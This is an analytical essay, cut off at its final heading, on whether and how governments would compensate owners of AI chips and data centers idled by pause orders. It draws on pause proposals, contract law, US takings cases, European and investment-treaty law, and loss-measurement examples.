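# Compensation for owners of AI compute idled by government order

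## What an order to idle AI compute would do, and who would lose money

AI compute means the specialized chips that train and run AI models, together with the data centers that house and power them. Private companies own most of those data centers. Several proposals for slowing AI development would have governments order the owners to idle much of this equipment. An idling order requires the owner to stop running the equipment for a period, but the owner keeps title to it. Whether the state would owe the owner money, how much, and out of whose budget are open questions. The sums at stake are large. Analysts at J.P. Morgan, cited in *After the AI Crash* (2026), expect $5 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure over five years.

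One of the deepest proposed cuts is the "soft pause" that Vitalik Buterin, founder of the Ethereum blockchain, floated in January 2025. In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, Buterin (2025) mainly argued for speeding up defensive technologies and reserved the pause for a critical moment. The goal, as Windows Central quoted Buterin, was to be able to "reduce worldwide available compute by ~90-99% for 1-2 years" to buy time to prepare. Industrial-scale AI hardware would carry a trusted chip that lets it run only while it receives new signatures each week from international bodies. No signature could authorize one machine without authorizing all the others, so a government using such a switch could not exempt the owners who would lose the most money by stopping.

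### Training bans, power-off and removal

How much an owner loses depends on what the chips may still be used for. The mildest restriction forbids only the largest training runs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research group that wants to halt the race to superhuman AI, has drafted a treaty along these lines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, a count of arithmetic steps) and require approval for runs above 10^22. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a declared and monitored facility, but owners would keep title to their chips and could still run existing models for customers (inference).

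For a big site this is still a severe limit on training. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 100,000 H100s would reach the banned level in under three hours. The owner loses the difference between what the chips earned from frontier training and what they can earn from inference. An owner who switched alone might lose little. If every training cluster switched to inference in the same month, rental prices for compute would probably fall everywhere, and owners who had never hosted a large training run would lose money too. The treaty's technical body could also cap the speed of the chips or the bandwidth between them to make inference easier to tell apart from training, which would reduce output further.

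Switching chips off eliminates all their revenue. Under Article VII of the MIRI draft, owners must switch hardware off whenever the technical body decides it cannot verify what the chips are doing, and inspectors or other approved methods must then confirm that the hardware stays off. Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, treats this as a last resort in *The Closing Window* (2026). States would disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it, which would end the economic benefits of inference and make restraint much more costly.

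A power-off could last longer than Buterin's one to two years. Scher and colleagues see two options for chips whose built-in security nobody trusts yet: keep inspectors on site continuously, or leave the chips off until better monitoring technology exists. They estimate that secure on-chip monitoring will take two to five more years to develop. If rival states refused each other's inspectors access to running machines, the chips would stay off until that technology was ready.

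Three terms describe an owner's position during a power-off:

- **Avoided cost** is spending that stops when the equipment stops, such as most of the power bill.
- **Uncovered fixed cost** is spending that continues and that no revenue, insurance or other aid meets. Loan repayments and rent are the obvious cases.
- **Lost profit** is the revenue the owner would have earned, less avoided costs.

Delay alone would also reduce the value of idled chips. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically have a life cycle of only a few years, so an owner who gets a chip back intact after two years may have lost much of its earning life. Their draft also bans research into more efficient chips, which might reduce this loss, because chips go out of date more slowly when no better ones are coming. An idling order without such a ban would hurt owners more, since their machines would have to compete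 with newer ones when switched back on.

Permanent removal costs the owner the remaining value of the chips, whereas a power-off costs the income from a limited period. The MIRI draft requires permanent removal in any country that withdraws from the treaty. During a 12-month notice period, the country must hand its large chip clusters over to approved control outside its territory or make them permanently inoperable. Even scrap value is doubtful, because the draft forbids selling components from decommissioned chips without the technical body's permission. A payment for permanently removing equipment from use is a buyback, and a government that pays one has no reason to cover storage, guards or a restart as well.

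A real order from June 2026 restricted hardware less than any of these. The US government took two models made by the AI company Anthropic offline for 18 days but left the hardware free for other work. Anthropic therefore lost the business those two models would have brought in, less whatever the same chips earned in the meantime. Because no chip had to be idle, the episode is a poor guide to the price of an idle chip, whether or not anyone was paid for those 18 days.

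### What the plans offer owners

Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would "impose costs on industry and financial markets". They touch on paying owners in two places, both about gathering chips into monitored sites. Their notes on Article V suggest that the United States could use the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which allows the government to seize private property for public purposes if it pays just compensation. In an appendix on finding chips, they propose that governments buy chips outright, or let owners keep control of chips housed in monitored facilities and offer subsidized electricity as an incentive to move them. Governments could also buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody repairs them in secret.

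The same appendix rates each method by cluster size, with storage and compensation programs rated very useful for clusters of 16 to 100 H100s, somewhat useful at 1,000, and given no mark at 10,000 or above. This makes sense if the money is meant to help find hardware, since a site with 100,000 chips is hard to hide, while the owner of a few racks may need a reason to come forward. But it leaves out the owners of the largest clusters, who have the most to lose. The draft includes no payment for a power-off under Article VII. The only funding it provides for is the treaty organization's own budget, which the leading member states would cover.

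Barnett does not discuss paying owners either, although part of the argument points that way. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, and warns that large investments, such as the current data center buildout, will rest on the assumption that AI keeps improving. Compensation is one of the few tools that could soften that opposition. (It could also encourage more building beforehand, if investors came to count on it.)

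The other detailed plan is *AI 2040*, known as Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The group, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". Semafor described its aim as a temporary pause in frontier AI research through cooperation between the United States and China. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, the two countries would find about 98.5% of existing chips and move them to licensed data centers that each side can audit. The monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare. Existing companies would keep selling their services and training models, with training subject to a shared ceiling on capabilities.

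Most chips in Plan A therefore keep earning, and the summary describes no payment to their owners. A company that moves its chips to a licensed site would still lose business during the weeks of the move, and the landlord of its old building would be left with an empty hall and an expensive power connection. Plan A also provides for destroying chips built after the deal if the deal collapses, though buyers of those chips would know the risk when they bought them.

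No published scheme appears to set out what a government would pay the owners of AI compute that it orders them to switch off.

### One data center and its contracts

Suppose a site holds 100,000 H100s. At the 2025 prices that Scher and colleagues give, the chips cost roughly $3 billion. They draw 70 megawatts before cooling. A property company owns the building, and a specialist computing company owns the chips and borrowed heavily to buy them. A large cloud company rents all the chips and rents them out to an AI developer. Many sites are simpler. Where one giant company owns the building and the chips and also develops the models, it bears nearly the whole loss, and there is little dispute over who should be compensated.

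Normally, the developer's customers pay the developer, the developer pays the cloud company, the cloud company pays the chip owner, and the chip owner pays the landlord, the lender and the power supplier. A power-off order stops the customers' payments to the developer. The contracts between these parties determine how far the losses spread beyond the developer.

Contracts for reserved computing capacity often include a take-or-pay term, which requires the customer to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. This term usually doesn't protect a chip owner who cannot deliver the capacity, as would happen under a power-off order. Many contracts also have a force majeure clause, which excuses a party from performing when an outside event, often including government action, prevents it from doing so. In a power-off, the cloud company renting the chips would therefore probably stop paying, and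 the chip owner would bear the loss.

Under a training ban, the same contract would have nearly the opposite effect. The chips would remain available and the cloud company would still owe its fee, even if the developer wanted the machines only for a training run that is now illegal. The cloud company would bear the loss, or the developer would if it had signed a take-or-pay term of its own. American courts have been reluctant to excuse customers in this position. In *Lloyd v. Murphy* (1944), the Supreme Court of California held a car dealer to the lease on a showroom after wartime federal orders had sharply restricted the sale of new cars. The dealer could still sell some cars or use the site for something else, so the court found that the orders had made the lease less profitable but had not destroyed its value. The same reasoning would apply to a cloud company that can still sell inference.

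Who loses money also depends on the data center lease and on whether the order is addressed to the chip owner or the landlord. Landlords of data centers commonly promise space, cooling and a supply of power, and leave the machines to the tenant. If the order forbids the chip owner to run its chips, the landlord is still providing what it promised, so the rent is due. If the order instead tells the landlord to cut the power, the chip owner may have a right to withhold rent, because the landlord is no longer supplying everything in the lease. Both orders would have the same effect on AI development but put the loss on different companies, so officials would need to look at typical leases to choose deliberately who bears it.

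The lender looks safe as long as the chip owner can make its repayments. These continue through the closure, and for a company that bought its chips on credit they may well be the largest uncovered fixed cost. If the company defaults, the lender takes over chips that it isn't allowed to run and can hardly sell, since every likely buyer is under the same order. Lenders often secure their loans on the borrower's customer contracts as well, but those will have stopped bringing in money. Loan agreements can also give the lender first claim on insurance money and state compensation, so a payment intended to keep the chip owner in business could go straight to the lender.

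The power supplier's loss depends largely on whether it can sell the electricity to someone else. A large customer typically pays one charge for energy and another for keeping the connection available, and only the energy charge stops when the chips are idled. A supplier with other buyers and spare grid capacity may lose very little. A supplier that built a substation for this site alone will rely on the minimum payment in its contract, so whoever signed for the power bears the cost.

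Staff have the least contractual protection. Some keep their jobs, because somebody has to guard the equipment, maintain the building and let the inspectors in, but contractors who work by the hour do not. Scher and colleagues worry most about AI researchers, who may lose their jobs because of their treaty's separate research restrictions. As a precedent they cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which kept former Soviet nuclear scientists employed in peaceful work. They have given more thought to paying researchers than to paying the owners of large data centers.

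The company in this chain that loses money may not be the one with a claim against the state. The most natural claimant is the owner of the property that the order binds, here the chip owner. The cloud company and the developer hold only contracts, which the law may treat quite differently. Suppose the cloud company owes the chip owner 100 a month under a contract that survives the order, and the state pays the chip owner another 100 a month for its idle chips. The chip owner then collects 200 a month, while the cloud company bears the whole loss and receives nothing. If the cloud company had been free to stop paying, the state's 100 would have exactly replaced the chip owner's missing fee. A government can avoid this double payment by subtracting what the owner still receives from its customers, but it has to see the contracts to do so. Companies can also settle part of the matter among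 themselves. Land leases have long included clauses on who receives the money if the state takes the site, and compute contracts could include similar ones.

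## When the law obliges a state to pay

In the United States, the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment creates the duty to pay, and a government action that triggers this duty is called a taking. Courts first ask whether the government has seized or occupied the property, and then whether its rules have removed every economic use. If neither has happened, they weigh three factors to decide whether the rules go far enough to count as a taking. Owners who can show a seizure or a total loss of economic use usually have little left to dispute except the amount of compensation, while those who depend on the three factors usually lose.

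### Seizure, occupation and total loss

The leading case on seizing movable goods is *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). Under a federal program to steady raisin prices, growers had to hand over 47 percent of their crop in 2002–03 and 30 percent the next year, free of charge. Marvin and Laura Horne refused, and the government fined them the market value of the raisins they withheld, about $480,000, plus a penalty of just over $200,000. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the government must pay when it takes personal property (anything other than land and buildings), just as it must when it takes a house. The growers' right to any leftover proceeds did not remove that duty.

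A government that moved AI chips to its own warehouse would therefore owe their market value. It would probably owe the same if it left the chips in the owner's racks but claimed the right to dispose of them. An order to switch the chips off counts as regulation, even if the owner loses as much. Chief Justice Roberts acknowledged in *Horne* that seizing raisins and limiting their production could hurt a grower equally, but wrote that the Constitution is concerned with means as well as ends.

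Monitoring an idled data center could require the state to pay for physically occupying the property. In *Loretto* (1982), the Supreme Court found a taking where New York law forced a landlord to accept a cable box on an apartment roof. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), it found a taking where California let union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. Inspectors stationed in a data center for a year would be there far longer. But *Cedar Point* exempts inspections that the government requires as a condition of a license, so a state that licensed large clusters first could probably send in inspectors without owing compensation. Without a license, the state would probably owe only for the space the inspectors and their devices took up, which is worth little compared with the idle chips.

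Companies that rent the chips have weaker claims than the owner. During the First World War, the government requisitioned a steel maker's entire output, and Omnia lost a valuable contract to buy some of that steel. The Supreme Court held in 1923 that the government had frustrated Omnia's contract without taking it, and so owed Omnia nothing. A cloud company that rents chips from their owner would be in much the same position if the state seized or idled them.

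The rule on total loss comes from *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992). David Lucas had paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots, and the state then banned houses on them. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a regulation which removes all economically beneficial use of land is a taking, unless principles of property law, such as nuisance, already prohibited that use.

A remark in the same opinion weakens chip owners' claims. The majority wrote that because states have long controlled commercial dealings closely, an owner of personal property ought to know that new regulation might make it worthless, at least if its only productive use is sale or manufacture for sale. Chip owners could argue that this condition excludes them, since they earn money by running chips, not by selling them. A government would reply that renting out computing power is also a commercial dealing.

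Judges have disagreed about whether the total-loss rule applies to property other than land. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, describes a split in *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, where a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose their formulas. One judge in the majority applied the rule to trade secrets, while the other would have limited it to land and found a taking under the three-factor test.

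### Temporary limits

The rulings on temporary restrictions matter most because an idling order ends after a set time. In *First English* (1987), a flood had destroyed a church's campground buildings in Los Angeles County, and the county had forbidden the church to rebuild. The Supreme Court held that if a ban takes all use of land, the government must pay for the time the ban was in force, even after a repeal. But the Court only assumed that a taking had occurred, and a California court later decided that none had.

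*Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) made temporary takings much harder to prove. A regional agency had stopped most building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a plan. The landowners argued that they had lost all economic use of their land for that period. The Court refused to treat the 32 months as a separate piece of property that the agency had taken in full. The majority reasoned that a temporary ban does not make land worthless, because the value recovers when the ban ends. Courts therefore judge temporary bans under the three-factor test, though the majority suggested that a moratorium of more than a year may deserve special skepticism.

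The closest precedent to an idling order is the U.S. War Production Board's order of October 8, 1942, which required nonessential gold mines to close. Operators had seven days to stop new development and 60 days to stop everything except maintenance. The order exempted small mines and let the others apply for exceptions. The Board wanted to save scarce equipment and hoped that gold miners would move to copper and other essential mines, though few did. It lifted the order on June 30, 1945.

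Six mine owners won in the Court of Claims after the government ordered their mines closed, and the government estimated that it might owe $30 million to $60 million. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the ruling in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), and the owners got nothing. The Court found that the government had never occupied the mines or used their equipment, that the order was a reasoned wartime measure, and that the owners' losses were incidental to lawful regulation. Seven years earlier, the Court had made the government pay for running a coal mine it had seized to prevent a strike, so possession clearly mattered. Justice Harlan dissented in *Central Eureka* because he saw no practical difference between closing the mines and temporarily taking possession of them.

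This is a strong precedent for a government that wants to idle chips for a year. Owners could try to distinguish it by arguing that the country was at war, and that the gold was still in the ground in 1945, whereas an AI chip left off for that long would have lost much of its earning life. The second point also weakens *Tahoe-Sierra* as applied to chips, because their value doesn't recover when the ban ends.

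In the mine cases, the Court of Claims also rejected the claims of three other companies because they could not show that they would have kept operating without the order. Supply rules had already cut gold mines off from new machinery. An owner whose chips did not yet have a power connection would face the same objection.

### A 12-month order under the three-factor test

Suppose a federal order keeps the 100,000-chip site from the earlier example switched off for 12 months. The owner keeps the chips, so the order is not a seizure. Most of the chips will earn money again, and other tenants could use the building, so a claim of total loss would probably fail too. The remaining test comes from *Penn Central* (1978), in which New York City owed the owner of Grand Central Terminal nothing for refusing to allow an office tower on top of it. The test's three factors are the economic impact of the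 rule, its interference with reasonable investment-backed expectations, and the character of the government's action.

The economic impact of an order depends heavily on the age of the chips. In this illustration, a chip earns 100 in its first year and 30 percent less in each later year, and is worthless after five years. The table shows the share of the chip's remaining revenue that an order would remove, before subtracting avoided costs.

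| Age of chip when the order begins | 12-month order | 24-month order |
|---|---|---|
| New | 36% | 61% |
| Two years | 46% | 78% |
| Three years | 59% | 100% |
| Four years | 100% | 100% |

Courts have let very large losses go uncompensated. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the Supreme Court upheld a Los Angeles ban on brickmaking that cut the value of one owner's land from $800,000 to $60,000, or by more than 92 percent. By that standard, a 36 percent loss on new chips is unlikely to support a claim. Owners of four-year-old chips could argue that they had lost everything, but they would have had little revenue left to earn from them. An owner's claim is strongest when a 24-month order idles chips midway through their useful lives.

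Owners' expectations support their claims more strongly if they bought their chips before anyone in government proposed idling. A buyer who ordered chips after a bill or draft treaty was proposed would have a weaker claim. Written assurances strengthen an owner's claim, and a license that mentions possible shutdowns weakens it.

The character of the action is the least predictable factor. An order that idled every large cluster for safety reasons, without giving the government use of the chips, would resemble *Central Eureka*. Owners would respond by citing *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), where the Supreme Court said the Takings Clause bars the government from making a few people bear costs that the whole public should bear. A handful of companies own most of the large clusters, and everyone would benefit from a pause.

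The government would probably win a case over a single 12-month order that applied to everyone, but its position would weaken if it renewed the order. *As Governments Move to Pause Data Center Development*, a client alert from the law firm Vorys, rates takings claims as stronger where officials extend a moratorium repeatedly, apply it selectively or use it as a disguised ban.

### The Hill County suit

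A 2026 lawsuit in Texas might have tested some of these arguments on data centers, but the parties settled. On May 12, Hill County's commissioners voted three to two to halt new data center construction in unincorporated areas for up to a year. RCM Hill, a developer planning a 1,235-megawatt site there, sued in federal court on May 27. According to its *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026), the company had spent nearly $1 million and held contracts to buy more than 800 acres at roughly $100,000 an acre. The county appraisal district valued most of that land at $7,100 an acre, so the company argued that the moratorium had made its contracts worth less than nothing. It alleged a total loss or, failing that, a *Penn Central* taking, and put the county's potential liability at more than $100 million.

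The total-loss claim looks weak. Farmland at $7,100 an acre still has a use, and the landowners in *Tahoe-Sierra* made a similar argument about a much longer ban and lost. RCM Hill had a better argument under state law, because Texas counties have only the powers that the constitution or a statute gives them. The county's attorney told the commissioners before the vote that they probably lacked the authority.

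The commissioners rescinded the moratorium on June 4 to protect taxpayers from liability, according to KERA News' *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements* (2026). The company continued its suit for a while, arguing that the county had owed compensation from the moment it voted for the moratorium. It then withdrew the suit, and the county agreed to pay $100,000 toward the company's attorney fees, or 0.1 percent of the claim, as KXXV's *Data center developer drops lawsuit after U-turn by Hill County* reported. The suit set no precedent on takings, but together with the doubts about legal authority, it was enough to make a rural county rescind its moratorium within a month.

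Other developers have relied more on state law. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, another law firm's alert, describes a North Carolina suit by a company that says it spent more than $11 million on a 750-megawatt project after the county confirmed in a zoning permit that the use was allowed. The company claims vested rights, meaning that later rules cannot undo an approval it has already relied on. In July 2026, New York's governor imposed a one-year pause on environmental permits for data centers above 50 megawatts. All these measures stop new projects. The owner of a running data center has a better claim to have relied on the old rules, because it has already built the center with official approval.

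### Emergencies and pandemic closures

Musser notes that governments can sometimes take property in an emergency without paying. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court denied compensation for oil terminals in Manila that the US Army had blown up as Japanese troops approached. The exception fits cases where the danger is so close that the property would soon be lost or become harmful anyway. An order to cut power to a cluster running a dangerous AI system might qualify. Idling a whole industry for a year so that institutions can prepare is closer to planning than to emergency action, and it would become harder to justify as an emergency measure with each month. However, judges tend to defer to the government on national security, so the exception might extend further than the older cases suggest.

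The closest modern test came during the pandemic, when governments closed thousands of healthy businesses at once. American owners mostly failed to get compensation. In *Friends of Danny DeVito v. Wolf* (2020), for instance, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania, relying on *Tahoe-Sierra*, rejected a takings claim against the governor's closure order because the closure was temporary.

Landlords did better against the federal ban on evictions, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) imposed in September 2020. They sued for lost rent in July 2021, in *Darby Development Co. v. United States*. The next month, in a separate case, the Supreme Court found that the CDC had almost certainly exceeded its powers. A trial judge dismissed *Darby*, but in August 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in most claims for money against the federal government,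 revived it 2–1. The majority compared the ban to the access rule in *Cedar Point* because landlords had to leave non-paying tenants in their buildings.

The appeals court decided only that the landlords' complaint described a physical taking, so they still had to prove one. The landlords' lobby has overstated this result. Poist (2025), in *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry's Moratorium Lawsuit Win*, wrote for the National Apartment Association that the case was heading to financial recovery after the government let a November 2025 deadline for a Supreme Court appeal pass. The dissenting judge put the possible liability above $50 billion.

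Under *Darby*, the government could still owe money for the months in which an illegal idling order was in force, provided that officials had acted in good faith and within their normal duties. This matters because a president who wanted to idle chips quickly might rely on an old emergency statute, and a court might later find that the statute did not authorize the order. *Darby* would not help a chip owner show a physical taking, because an idling order does not force owners to accept an unwanted tenant.

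When the full U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit declined to rehear *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. US* (2025), its judges disagreed sharply about whether an unauthorized government act can be a taking. Judge Dyk, dissenting, cited more than a century of Supreme Court cases for the rule that only an authorized act can be a taking. On that view, an owner facing an illegal order can ask a court to stop it but cannot claim compensation under the Fifth Amendment. Judge Chen voted with the majority but called for the Supreme Court to settle the question.

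Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, was stricter. In March 2022 it rejected a claim by the owner of a hotel and restaurant in Brandenburg, which had to close to the public for about six and a half weeks in spring 2020 although nobody there was infected. The owner had received €60,000 in emergency aid and sued for about €27,000 more. German law on infectious diseases compensates people whom the authorities bar from work because they may be infectious, but the court refused to extend it to businesses with no infections. It also declined to apply its own case law on sacrifices for the public good. It held that the legislature should deal with losses on this scale, through aid programs if it chose.

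In May 2023 the same court rejected a hairdresser's claim over a six-week closure, finding the burden reasonable partly because the state had offered aid. A 12-month order with no aid would be much harder to defend on that reasoning. Germany's constitutional court has been more generous to owners of nuclear plants, whose closure was permanent.

### The European Convention and investment treaties

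Most European states must also respect Article 1 of Protocol No. 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the property of companies as well as individuals. The European Court of Human Rights distinguishes between depriving owners of property and controlling its use. A state that deprives an owner must normally pay an amount reasonably related to the property's value. An idling order would almost certainly count as control of use, which requires a fair balance between the public interest and the owner's, and compensation is only one of the factors judges weigh.

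Owners have lost hard cases under this test. Ireland temporarily closed a harbor to mussel-seed fishing in 2008 to comply with EU law, and a mussel company lost income as a result. In *O'Sullivan McCarthy Mussel Development v. Ireland* (2018), the court found no violation even though Ireland had paid nothing, noting among other things that the company did not have to stop all its operations. British firms that only removed meat from cattle heads lost their entire business during the mad cow crisis of 1996, and the body that then screened complaints for the court rejected theirs too. The Convention protects future income only if the owner has already earned it or has an enforceable claim to it.

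Very long restrictions can still breach the Convention. In *Sporrong and Lönnroth v. Sweden* (1982), the court ruled for two Stockholm property owners who had faced building bans and the threat of expropriation for many years. An order of one or two years is far shorter, but chips age much faster than buildings. In a war or an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, a state can suspend the property clause to the extent strictly required.

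Foreign owners may be able to claim under an investment treaty. These treaties let investors from one country bring claims against the government of another before an arbitration tribunal, which usually awards money and leaves the disputed measure in place. *Machines Fight Back* (2026), an analysis of the Hill County suit by the law firm K&L Gates, suggests that such treaties may protect data center investors better than domestic law does. It adds that a company must arrange its ownership to qualify before a dispute becomes reasonably foreseeable. A dispute over idled chips may become foreseeable early, since proposals to idle them are already public. Many owners cannot use a treaty at all, because a US company cannot bring such a claim against its own government, and no treaty lets British, German or Japanese investors take the United States to arbitration.

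Most investment treaties require compensation for indirect expropriation, a measure that destroys an investment's value without transferring title. Recent US treaties define it using factors from *Penn Central*. Tribunals usually look for a lasting loss, so a temporary order is less likely to qualify. Tribunals also recognize a police-powers defense, under which a state owes nothing for genuine, non-discriminatory regulation in the public interest. A tribunal applied this defense in *Methanex v. United States* (2005), when a Canadian methanol producer challenged California's ban on a gasoline additive. The tribunal left room for a different result where a government had given an investor specific commitments, and governments competing for data centers give investors assurances.

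The duty of fair and equitable treatment is a more promising ground for a temporary order. Tribunals ask whether the state acted arbitrarily, denied fair procedure or broke assurances on which the investor had relied. *S.D. Myers v. Canada* (2000) gives an idea of how the two standards can diverge. Canada had closed its border to exports of a toxic waste for about 16 months, which shut out an American waste-treatment company. The tribunal found no expropriation, because the closure only delayed the company's business. It still held Canada liable, since officials had wanted to protect Canadian competitors and had treated the company unfairly, and it later awarded about C$6 million. An idling order that spared domestic owners or a state-backed AI developer would invite the same kind of claim. (Vattenfall, a Swedish utility, brought a treaty claim over Germany's nuclear closures.)

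Many treaties contain a security exception, and its wording can decide the case. After Argentina's economic collapse in 2001, two American investors in its gas industry brought similar claims under the same treaty. The tribunal in *CMS* (2005) refused to excuse Argentina, but the one in *LG&E* (2006) excused it for about 17 months and left the investors to bear their losses for that period. The exception in the current US model treaty covers measures that a state itself "considers necessary" for its essential security, which leaves arbitrators much less to review. A state that ordered chips idled would have a strong defense under that wording, particularly if it had already publicly treated advanced AI as a security threat.

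### Claims procedures written into the statute

Because so much of this is uncertain, a legislature may prefer to decide in advance how owners can claim compensation. Two American cases about trade secrets suggest that doing so also helps the law survive a court challenge. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned a federal statute under which pesticide makers gave test data to the Environmental Protection Agency, which could use the data to approve competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that this use could be a taking if the company had submitted the data while the law promised secrecy. But the Court let the program continue because the statute sent disputes over payment to arbitration, and a company that still hadn't received just compensation could sue the government for the rest.

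The Massachusetts tobacco law in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* had no mechanism for paying anyone, and the appeals court struck it down. Such a mechanism matters because the Fifth Amendment permits takings as long as the government pays. If owners have a dependable way to get their money, a court has little reason to block the measure while they argue about the amount. Musser argues that an arbitration step also makes judges less likely to second-guess the sum.

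A federal idling statute would already have some protection because the Tucker Act lets owners sue the United States for compensation. A state or county cannot rely on that act. A built-in compensation procedure would still help the federal government, since litigation is slow. *Darby* was still at an early stage four years after the landlords sued, and a chip owner with loan repayments due could go bankrupt long before then.

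A government might also try to avoid claims by making owners waive compensation in exchange for a license to run a large cluster. *Monsanto* offers some support for this, because the company knew the conditions when it submitted its later data in return for permission to sell pesticides. In *Horne*, however, the Court confined that reasoning to benefits such as a permit to sell hazardous chemicals and refused to treat the ordinary sale of raisins as a benefit granted by the state. The waiver's validity would therefore depend on whether judges saw permission to run a large AI cluster as a benefit like a pesticide permit, or saw running one as ordinary commerce like selling raisins.

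## How the owner's loss is measured

Whether a court awards compensation or a legislature offers it, someone has to estimate the owner's loss. Four methods are common, and for a single closure the largest estimate can be several times the smallest.

Consider an invented data center that earns $1,500 million a year. Avoided costs are $150 million a year, mainly electricity, and unavoidable running costs, such as guards, maintenance, insurance and property tax, are $100 million. Interest on the owner's loans comes to $250 million. Depreciation, the accounting charge that spreads the price of equipment over its years of use, comes to $650 million. A government then idles the site for 12 months. (Figures for this site are in millions of dollars from here on.)

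| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cash fixed costs | unavoidable running costs + interest | 100 + 250 = 350 |
| Total fixed costs | cash fixed costs + depreciation | 350 + 650 = 1,000 |
| Lost profit | revenue − avoided costs | 1,500 − 150 = 1,350 |
| Fall in market value | value without the order − value with it | depends on later chip prices |

"Lost profit" is a slightly misleading name, because it includes the money that would have paid the fixed costs. Profit in the everyday sense is what remains after every cost: 1,500 − 150 − 100 − 250 − 650 = 350. That 350 is the whole difference between total fixed costs and lost profit. (It matches the cash fixed costs only by coincidence.)

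A payment of 350 covers the year's bills but leaves the owner with older chips and no money toward replacing them. With 1,000 the owner breaks even, and with 1,350 it is as well off as if the order had never been issued. Pandemic grants to closed businesses often followed the fixed-cost approach.

Cash fixed costs exclude repayments of loan principal, which can be large. An owner who borrowed 3,500 and must repay it evenly over five years owes 700 a year on top of the interest. The owner could default even if the government paid all the cash fixed costs, unless the lender agreed to wait.

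Both fixed-cost measures also depend on how the owner paid for the chips. Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* that CoreWeave, a company that rents out Nvidia chips, pays 7 percent on nearly all its debt, while buyers of its plain bonds now want 15 to 16 percent. At 15 percent, interest on the example's loan would exceed 500, and cash fixed costs would rise from 350 to more than 600. A company that bought the same chips with its own savings would have cash fixed costs of only 100. Lost profit is 1,350 in all three cases. A government that reimbursed interest would therefore pay the most to owners who had borrowed at the highest rates.

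Depreciation is easier to dispute than interest, because nobody knows how long an AI chip stays useful. Epoch AI, a research group, models the annual cost of a 1-gigawatt data center at about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. An owner filing a claim would gain by arguing for a short life, even if its published accounts assume a long one. Tax returns won't settle how long the chips stay useful. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) points out that US law lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment upfront. The owner's return for the year of the closure might therefore show no depreciation on the chips.

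### The example at 2026 prices

The invented figures fit a site with about 100 megawatts of servers whose chips are roughly a year old. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. At that rate, the site would cost $4.4 billion. If the computing hardware lasts five or six years and the rest lasts 15, annual depreciation is between $590 million and $690 million. An owner who borrowed 80 percent of the cost at 7 percent would pay about $250 million a year in interest. The capital cost is similar for the next generation of chips. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports an estimate by the manufacturer Foxconn that is 7 percent higher.

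Revenue is far less certain. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy modeled the finances of a new 100-megawatt site using Nvidia's GB200 chips. They assumed that each chip rents for $10 an hour and is in use 70 percent of the time, which gives revenue of nearly $200 million a month, or about $2,400 million a year. At the same usage, the example's $1,500 million would correspond to a rent of a little over $6 an hour. That is reasonable for a site with year-old chips or with customers on long contracts. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that such customers usually pay less than the on-demand price, and they expect a site's monthly revenue to fall, possibly into the tens of millions of dollars, before the owner replaces the chips.

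EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives mid-October prices of $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions and $3.53 as the median advertised rate. At 70 percent use, the 100,000-H100 site from the earlier discussion of contracts would earn about $1.7 billion a year at the transaction price and $2.2 billion at the advertised one. A compensation statute that set the owner's loss at "market rent" without defining the term would leave the owner and the government about $500 million a year apart on this site alone.

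The avoided cost of 150 looks high. At the electricity price and usage that Epoch AI assumes, a site of this size would pay about 60 a year for power, while Foxconn's estimate implies about 130. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports that Bernstein's analysts also find operating costs modest compared with capital costs, with power the largest item. Using 60 would raise lost profit from 1,350 to 1,440, or by less than 7 percent, so 150 is close enough to use here. Because the power bill is so small, an idling order saves the owner very little.

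Changing the rent matters much more. If the site earned 2,400, lost profit would be 2,250, while both fixed-cost measures would not change. If revenue fell to 1,150, the site would break even, and lost profit would equal total fixed costs, at 1,000. Below that revenue, an owner who received total fixed costs would be better off idle than running. A government that pays fixed costs therefore needs to cap payment at lost profit, or it will cover the losses of data centers that were already unprofitable.

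Rents have moved enough to make this a real risk. TrendForce's *Why GPU Rental Prices Keep Falling* reported that Nvidia's B200, a close relative of the GB200, rented for about $3.20 an hour in early 2025 and $2.80 later. By May 2026, the lowest on-demand price Phillips-Robins and colleagues could find for the GB200 was $10.50. The products and sellers differ, so the comparison is rough, but the example site would lose money heavily at $2.80 and be very profitable at $10.50.

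### What idle chips are worth

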